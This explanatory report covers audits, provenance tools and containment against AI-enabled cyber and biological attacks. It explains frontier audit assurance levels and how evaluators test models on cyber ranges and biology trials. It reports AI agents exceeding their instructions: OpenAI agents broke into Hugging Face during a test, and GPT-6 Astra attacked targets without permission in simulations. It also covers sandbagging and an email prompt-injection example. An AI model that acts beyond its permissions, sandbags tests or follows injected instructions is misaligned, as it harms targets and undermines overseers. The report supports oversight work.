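# Audits, provenance tools and containment plans against AI-enabled cyber and biological risks

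## How AI could aid cyber and biological attacks, and where each measure acts

Powerful AI systems could cause harm by attacking computers or misusing biology, or could help people do so. Audits, provenance tools and containment plans are measures against that harm. An audit establishes facts about an AI system and the company behind it. Provenance tools record or reveal the origin of things such as photographs, software updates and DNA sequences. Containment limits who can use a system, what it can reach while it runs, and how people can stop it. These measures act at different points between a capable system and an attack. Those points depend on how companies release their systems, who or what starts the attack, and whether the attack needs anything beyond a computer.

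### Models, releases and safeguards

The concern centres on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model drops out of this class as newer ones overtake it, but it remains as dangerous as before.

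A model's weights are the numbers produced by training it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can then screen requests, keep records and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. Some security researchers argue that this puts defenders at a disadvantage, because defenders work under the limits OpenAI sets on its access tier for them, while attackers can run open-weight models with the protections removed. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays this argument from TechCrunch.

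An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Given a command line, it can run a program, read the error message, change the program and try again for hours, whereas a model that only answers questions leaves that work to the user.

Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a capable model for harm, such as trained refusal or a filter on requests and answers. They are separate from the model's ability. For example, Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology,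 according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Filters also block honest users because much of the knowledge in both fields is dual-use. The same answer can help a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme, a security tester or a criminal hacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that skilled actors exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology queries, and has loosened them since. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's own assessment is that the newer safeguards are equally robust.

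### Misuse, theft and agents that exceed their instructions

Harm can start when someone with ordinary access to a model asks it for harmful help. An espionage group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002 misused Claude in this way in 2025. In biology the known cases are less clear. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". That wording describes a possible use of the work and is far from evidence that anyone built a weapon.

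Stealing a closed model's weights gives the thief something like an open-weight model, because the developer's filters run on the developer's servers and don't apply to the copy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests frontier models, found commitments on weight security in 11 of the 12 company policies then in existence. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models from November to January, partly to protect weights better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said that no security incident had prompted it.

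An AI agent that acts outside its instructions can do damage even when nobody involved is malicious. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The danger begins while the developer is still training and testing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate pathways to severe harm. It applies the second to internal development as well as to release. In August 2026, after incidents in its own cybersecurity testing, Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour.

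Some cases fit more than one of these categories. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's agent will read. Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages. An agent that complies acts against its user's wishes, but it does so because it followed a malicious person's instructions. The attacker needs no account with the developer, so identity checks don't prevent the attack, though limits on what the agent can access still help.

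### From a model to an attack

An AI-aided cyber attack must go through four steps to cause harm. First, the attacker needs access to a capable model, through an account, a download or theft. Second, the model must provide help that the attacker could not easily have got elsewhere. Third, the attacker must turn that help into an attack that works against the real target and its defences. Finally, the attack must do damage, which depends on what the target holds, how quickly its staff notice and whether they have backups.

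A biological attack begins with the same two steps, access and useful help. The attacker then has to obtain materials, carry out laboratory work and release the result. Several developers include these physical steps in their definitions of dangerous capability. In the policies METR collected, Meta describes low-skilled groups becoming able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. A separate Meta scenario covers skilled groups buying supplies and scaling up production. A 2025 version of Anthropic's policy referred to people who could create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it.

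An AI agent with the right tools can carry out a cyber attack from start to finish, but a biological attack requires a person or machine to handle the material. An attacker usually learns within seconds that a piece of code has failed, and can try again with little effort. A failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks without showing what went wrong, and written advice is a poor substitute for hands-on experience. Each physical step also involves people such as suppliers and laboratory staff, who are independent of the AI developer and may notice something suspicious.

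Biological risk is still no smaller a concern than cyber risk. A software maker can fix a flaw and send the fix to every customer, but there is no comparable remedy for an infectious agent that has begun to spread. The physical steps also hinder some attackers much less than others. A state weapons programme already has laboratories and trained staff, and Anthropic cites a 2026 United States intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes. A model could give such a programme ideas and speed up its work. Automation could lower the physical barrier further. OpenAI's highest biological threshold covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could complete the whole production cycle without human intervention.

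### What developers say their models can now do

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections. Many thresholds rest on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they have. The amount of uplift depends on which resources are used for comparison. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can cross it while adding little to what other current models already offer.

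OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. For cybersecurity, either of two conditions puts a model at Critical:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

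On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was its first to meet the Critical threshold. It based the finding on benchmarks and on expert-led tests against a browser and an operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the precautions for development, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

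On 5 November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026).

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* (2026), an outside assessment, describes the CB-2 question as whether a well-resourced team could use a model to replace the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon.

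In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic also treats two cheaper models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as meeting CB-1, so by the company's own account a small, fast model built for high-volume work now needs protection against this kind of misuse. Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards than the two cheaper models, and these also restrict research that could be beneficial.

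Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, did not change the CB-2 finding. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's decision but objected to how the company reached it. He says that scores rise with each model and Anthropic judges each time that they are not yet high enough, without making clear what result would have changed its conclusion. He has the same complaint about Anthropic's upper cyber tier, which covers fully autonomous operations with newly developed means of attack, and which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not reach. The complaint seems fair, because outsiders can't tell whether a judgement was careful or merely convenient if the company doesn't state what would trigger the threshold.

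The labels also cannot be compared directly between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels differently and each grades its own models. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra and Anthropic's placement of Mythos 5.2 below its upper cyber tier therefore do not establish which model is more dangerous.

### Where each measure acts

Containment acts most directly on the chain of steps leading to an attack. Identity checks and weight security limit who can get access to a model. Confinement, the part of containment that limits what a running model can reach, can keep an agent from acting on a real target. The ability to shut a model down matters once something has gone wrong. Safeguards such as refusals and filters work alongside these limits, at the step where a model would give an attacker useful help.

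Provenance tools mostly act later, and they depend on others to act on the results. A signed record can show that a software update did not come from its supposed maker, but the computer or its administrator still has to reject the update. Checks that combine information about a DNA order's sequence and its buyer can lead a supplier to refuse the sale. A hidden mark in AI-generated text may help an investigator after a fraud without having helped to prevent it.

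An audit acts on the chain only indirectly. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor may discover that a filter misses a whole class of requests, or that too many employees can copy the weights. The audit's effect then depends on whether the developer, a customer or a government acts on the finding.

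| Step | Cyber attack | Biological attack | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Account, download or theft | The same | Identity checks, weight security |
| Useful help | Finding flaws, writing attack code | Advice, design, troubleshooting | Refusals, filters, monitoring |
| Preparation | A working attack on the real target | Materials, then laboratory work | Confinement of agents, signed software, checks on DNA orders |
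| Harm | Damage to systems or data | Release | Shutdown and incident response; public health measures |

Because no single barrier is reliable, developers use several in layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers that range from isolated environments during research to protections against misuse after release. How much protection the layers add together depends on whether they fail for the same reasons, as an example with invented figures shows.

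Suppose that trained refusals, a filter and account monitoring each stop 90% of harmful attempts, and that attackers make 10,000 attempts. If the barriers fail independently, 1,000 attempts get past the refusals, 100 of those get past the filter and 10 of those get past the monitoring, or 1 in 1,000 overall. If the same attempts defeat all three barriers, 1,000 get through, or 1 in 10, and the filter and the monitoring add nothing. In an intermediate case, where the filter and the monitoring each stop half of the attempts that reach them, 250 get through, or 1 in 40.

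Being able to retry helps cyber attackers more than biological attackers, because their attempts can be much faster. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt needs 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and one with a 1 in 10 chance needs seven. An AI agent may be able to make 693 attempts at a cyber attack in an afternoon, while even seven attempts in a laboratory could take months.

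Real barriers probably fall somewhere between failing independently and all failing together. A disguise that persuades a model that a request is ordinary research may well persuade a filter too, and an attacker who steals the weights escapes both the filter and the monitoring. A DNA supplier examines the order and the buyer, not the conversation with the model, so a clever prompt does not help at that point, although the model might still advise on how to avoid the check. Published figures rarely show how much these failures overlap. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get past its safeguards, but this measures only one layer. An auditor who tested three such layers separately would find that each blocked roughly 90% of attempts, whether the three together let through 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The auditor can distinguish these cases only by attacking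 all the layers together.

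## What an audit of an AI company is

Attacking all of a model's safeguards together is one part of an audit. An auditor also checks the company's claims about itself, which requires information the company does not publish. People in the field use several related terms for parts of this work, often loosely.

### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it. Evaluators typically give a system questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. They might test how well a model finds flaws in software or whether it lies to its users. They can also study a company's safety procedures.

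Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. A developer might state how much computing power it used to train a model, or that a filter screens every biology request. An evaluator could find that the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests without knowing whether the company has switched it on for every customer. A verifier would check whether it is on for all of them, and could do so without measuring how well it works.

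Brundage and colleagues define an audit as measuring a company against a standard, using non-public information. The auditor must come from outside the company, so an internal audit department does not qualify, even if it has some independence from the product teams.

This definition assumes that there is a standard to audit against. Existing laws contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a developer have some kind of safety policy. An auditor could therefore find that a company had complied perfectly with a weak policy. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply industry best practice as well, including informal practice. Few detailed criteria exist yet. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1, the first standard from a group of evaluation organisations, an early "bronze standard". It covers matters such as the evaluator's identity, access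 and freedom to publish, but not how good a biology filter must be.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end with a list of faults and no certificate. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes a proposal for governments to license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that opted in would gain partial protection from legal liability. Scholl opposes the idea and points to the credit rating agencies that gave bundles of risky loans their top grade before the 2008 financial crash. Customers can rely on a certificate without reading the audit, but they may then miss the auditor's reservations.

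Lawmakers can use "audit" in a narrower sense. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, and these audits concern the developer's compliance programme. An auditor could find that a company follows its programme and still not know whether the programme makes a biological attack less likely.

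"Audit" has also been used more broadly. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an earlier paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, counts tests for dangerous abilities as a kind of audit and supports having a developer's own staff audit alongside outsiders. It uses a broad definition because standards for AI safety were still emerging, so in many areas an auditor had nothing to check compliance against.

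### What an auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor sends requests to a system and sees the answers, much as an ordinary user does. This can show that a model gives dangerous biological advice. But if the model refuses, the auditor cannot tell whether it is capable of giving such advice.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system produces its answers. It can include the probabilities the model gave to different possible words and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. In a test of hacking ability, the chain of thought might show that the model solved the problem and then deliberately gave a wrong answer. Evaluators call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

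White-box access lets an auditor inspect the whole model, including its architecture, weights and activations (the internal values it computes while processing a request). The auditor can then search for dangerous knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers.

Even a complete view of the model reveals little about the company around it. For example, the weights do not show who can copy them. Brundage and colleagues therefore add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and "helpful-only" models, which the developer has trained to assist without refusing. An auditor can compare one of these models with the public model to learn whether the public model is able to do the tasks it refuses.

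In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and that even this was unreliable. Companies sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, or substituted a weaker one when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. OpenAI has since agreed to show outside assessors material such as source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. Anthropic excludes details of its models' architecture, so the researchers do not have full white-box access.

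### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can assess a system correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness means judging a company by only one of its systems. Developers run many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. An auditor who tested only Claude Fable 5.2 would learn how well its cyber filters work, but not what approved organisations can do with Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

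Configuration drift occurs when the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested. A company can loosen a filter, add a tool or change the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) without changing the model's weights. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a new system prompt can justify a new audit. For example, a model with no offensive cyber skills of its own may gain some if its system prompt contains the documentation for attack software.

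Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. A model might refuse to plan a cyber attack but agree to write small pieces of code that each look harmless. An agent program that divides up the work and combines the results could then produce what the model refused to provide. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside strong controls, in which case testing the model alone would overstate the danger.

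The last form is a mismatch between security boundaries, where a company protects its public service well and its internal systems poorly. Its biology filter might withstand every attack made through the public interface, but a thief who stole the weights from a badly guarded store could run the model without the filter. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

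To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and its decision-making. Hardware matters because computing power that the company can't account for may be a sign of a model the auditor hasn't seen.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

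| Level | Duration | Access | Feasibility as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, some internal information | Achievable; early pilots done | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, internal records, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, given work on protecting secrets and standardising methods | $1 million or more |
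| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 | Possibly several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests, try to get around the safeguards, read the documents they receive and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. They take most of the company's statements on trust, so they cannot rule out concealment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not count such limited work as an audit.

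Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare its decisions with its policies, and check that the model in use is the one they examined. This can expose negligence and selective reporting of favourable results. They can still miss a secret training run or problems outside the sample.

In a level 3 audit, auditors continuously monitor the company's models and its use of computing power, and review major decisions as staff make them. They should be able to detect most concealment, including any undisclosed large training run. They could still miss a sophisticated deception in which someone corrupts the monitoring itself.

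At level 4, auditors assume that a well-resourced company may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams check the evidence, and specialists try to defeat the checking methods. Brundage and colleagues drew on arms control for this level and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify a safety agreement. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since granted access that meets part of level 2's requirements. But the level also depends on the auditor's methods, and an assessor who has an employee's laptop but never repeats the company's tests has not reached level 2.

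### One claim at four levels

A developer might claim that "our filters stop a novice from getting material help with a known biological agent". Before testing this claim, the auditor needs a definition of a novice, a list of agents and a baseline for "material help", since a novice could find some information in a library. "Stop" needs a number, such as the largest share of attempts that may succeed. The auditor must also establish which products the claim covers. The lists of access and methods in Brundage and colleagues suggest what would happen at each level, though they do not work through this example.

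At level 1, the auditor would request access to the product with the filter on and off, an overview of its other safeguards, and a written statement of where the filter runs. Biology specialists would then try a private set of questions in both settings. Testing with the filter off matters because a model that cannot answer the questions would make any filter look effective.

If all 300 attempts to get past the filter failed, the auditor could report finding no way through in this product during a three-week test, but not that the chance of success was zero. If the attempts are independent and resemble those of real novices, 300 failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a user who made 69 attempts would have an even chance of getting through at least once.

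At level 2, the auditor would request the developer's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would also ask for incident records, samples of test logs and interviews with the people who run the filter. They would repeat some of the company's filter tests, attack the safeguards much harder and look for sandbagging.

Checking that customers have the same filter would be difficult. Auditors can use statistical patterns in a model's answers to help confirm which model they are testing, but Brundage and colleagues say there has been little research on whether such methods can detect a changed filter. Auditors would probably need configuration records or repeated tests of the live product. They could then conclude that the company's results were reproducible, and that the filter worked as described in the products they sampled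 during the period they examined.

A level 3 auditor would ask to see every model, including those only employees use, and would follow changes as they happened. Automatic monitoring would raise an alert if someone made the filter less sensitive or exempted a customer from it. Records of computing use would help reveal any large undeclared training run that had produced another capable model. The auditor could conclude that the filter covered all the products in the claim and was still working, provided nobody had corrupted the monitoring.

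At level 4, the auditor would consider whether the company was secretly running an unfiltered copy for a few favoured users. Such a copy could use so little computing power that a level 3 auditor might miss it. The auditor would request tamper-evident logs, signed reports from the chips about their configuration, and the right to inspect data centres at short notice. If attempts to fool these checks failed, the auditor could conclude that no such copy had run, even if the company would have been willing to hide one.

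Even a level 4 auditor could be almost certain which filter ran and what it blocked, and still not know whether the answers the filter let through would help a novice in a biology laboratory. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

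### Borderline cases

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It is not an audit, however careful its evaluations are, because the developer wrote it. Brundage and colleagues compare it to a company's financial statements, which an auditor checks. Including an outside tester's results does not make the card an audit, since the developer still decides what else goes into it.

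A two-week outside test of a public product is an independent evaluation rather than an audit, mainly because the testers lack non-public information and cannot check what the company says about its internal practices. The test's length matters less, since a level 1 audit may also take only a few weeks. Such a test can still disprove some claims. If a company says its filter blocks every request for help with a particular biological agent, one request that clearly gets through proves it wrong, though failing to get one through is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

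An audit can reach a correct conclusion about a company's flagship model even if a less protected version is running inside the company, but applying that conclusion to the whole company is an error called portfolio blindness. A level 1 auditor could reasonably leave the internal version out and say so in the report. For a level 3 auditor, leaving it out would be a serious failure, because level 3 covers all the company's activities by default. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products, for example, would not have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

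### When a finding expires

Anthropic may be right that Fable 5.2's less restrictive biology filter is as robust as the previous one, but an audit of the previous filter could not establish that.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and software and users change their behaviour. They want every finding to state the conditions it depends on and the changes that would require a new review. For the biology filter, those conditions could include the versions of the model and filter, the filter's sensitivity, the products and customers it covers, and the tools available to the model. If one of these changed significantly, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower status until an auditor had reviewed it.

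Tools belong on that list because, with them, a system that could previously only describe a cyber attack might be able to carry one out, even if its weights have not changed. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand what a system can reach or influence, for example by connecting it to the internet.

Some audit findings stay accurate longer than others. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing them once or twice a year, with a separate review triggered by a new release, a major training run or a serious incident. Filter settings can change at any time and need continuous automatic monitoring. An annual audit like the one Illinois requires is therefore better suited to checking how a company makes decisions than to confirming that its biology filter still works.

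A fixed expiry date gives some protection against unreported changes, such as users discovering a new way around the filter while the company's settings stay the same.

Auditors still have to decide which changes are large enough to cancel a finding. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet for AI. Auditors would spend much of their time on trivial reviews if every minor software update cancelled a finding. But if only major releases did, a series of small adjustments could leave customers with a filter that no auditor had tested.

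## How auditors test for cyber and biological capability

Evaluators test an AI model for three separate things: what it can do with its safeguards off, whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them, and what the model does without being asked. A reassuring result on one can accompany an alarming result on another, as two OpenAI models show.

GPT-6 Astra can break into a simulated company network that the older GPT-5.6 Sol could not. It also refuses more often, in 91.5% of OpenAI's attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, against 59% for Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found Astra more likely to attack targets without permission. With its cyber filters off, Astra did so in 29.2% of simulated exercises, against 6.3% for Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).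 Which model a customer thought safer would therefore have depended on whether they saw the refusal figures or AISI's.

Refusing harmful requests does little to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions during legitimate work. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks doesn't show an auditor what the model will do for a user who asks for harm. A finding of low capability seems the most reassuring, since a model that can't attack a network can't do so for anyone, but the finding holds only for the tools, prompts and computing budget that the testers used.

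A model's capability with its safeguards off also suggests what downloadable models will later be able to do. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites AISI findings that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. He expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

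### Simulated network attacks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

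A real attack needs many such skills in the right order, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines and services with flaws that experts have arranged into a chain. Each chain starts just after the attacker has gained access to the network. Testers give an agent a goal, some tools and a limited number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The agent works alone, and testers score each run by how many steps it completes and whether it reaches the end.

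AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, so the seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

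Step counts let testers track the progress of models that never finish, but some steps indicate more danger than others. An agent that stops at step 18 may already have reached valuable data, or may have nothing an attacker could use. Failures can also be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial systems.

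By May, AISI had received a newer version of the same model, with no new product name. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

AISI sees cyber-attack ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Auditors therefore need to run cyber tests even on models that developers didn't train for hacking.

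Neither of these ranges had anyone defending it, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review of the design by the NCSC. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and that its designers did not deliberately leave a route in. The agent begins without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. Because there is no planned chain of steps to count, the clearest score is whether the agent gains that control.

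AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed; an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth early. Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

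Some test conditions helped the models. A misconfigured router in the simulation let them reach internal systems from the start. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

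The missing defenders matter even more given the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular. Astra scored 100% on network attack tasks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. These results are good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at breaking into networks and software, but much weaker evidence that it is better at staying hidden. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the word is a poor guide to how strong a network is, and auditors should list the defences that were running.

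### What a handful of runs can establish

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10, the best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, the chance of three or more successes in ten runs would be only about 2.5%, roughly the same as the chance of three or fewer at a true rate of 65%. An attacker would need about ten attempts for an even chance of success at the lower rate, but would probably succeed on the first attempt at the higher one.

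A model that fails every test run may still be capable of the task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Testers who see ten failures therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate of one in four. At that rate, an attacker who tried three times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

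| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
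| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, strengthens AISI's case for a real improvement.

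These intervals account only for chance variation between repeated runs on the same network, not for differences between networks, which are probably larger. At the newer Astra's median cost, 300 more runs on Zero Energy would cost about $50,000 and measure the model's success rate there very precisely, but AISI would learn hardly anything more about how the model would perform against a hospital or a bank. Testers would learn more from additional networks, but those take months to build.

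### Biology: questions, experts and laboratories

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, because evaluators cannot responsibly make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps. They instead use substitutes that each cover part of the process of making one.

The least expensive way to test a model is to ask it questions about biological facts, laboratory protocols or failed experiments and mark its answers. Evaluators can repeat the test on every new model and compare the scores. Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models now beat experts on these tests. But the tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work takes, or whether a user would know what to ask and apply a correct answer properly.

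In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, follow up on its answers and judge how much those answers would help. This suits thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, because nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that hasn't been made. But specialists know which questions to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, so they may get more out of a model than a novice would. Two panels may also disagree about what counts as serious help, which makes it hard to compare models tested by different people.

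A laboratory trial measures uplift most directly. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model and compare how many in each group complete the procedures. They can choose tasks that call for the relevant skills without producing anything dangerous.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Four of the people who could use a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned which results belonged to which group, so they could not choose a method to suit the outcome.

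With so few successes, the trial could detect only a large effect. A rough 95% interval for the effect of having a model runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the models could have doubled the novices' success rate, to about 13%, without the researchers being able to tell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

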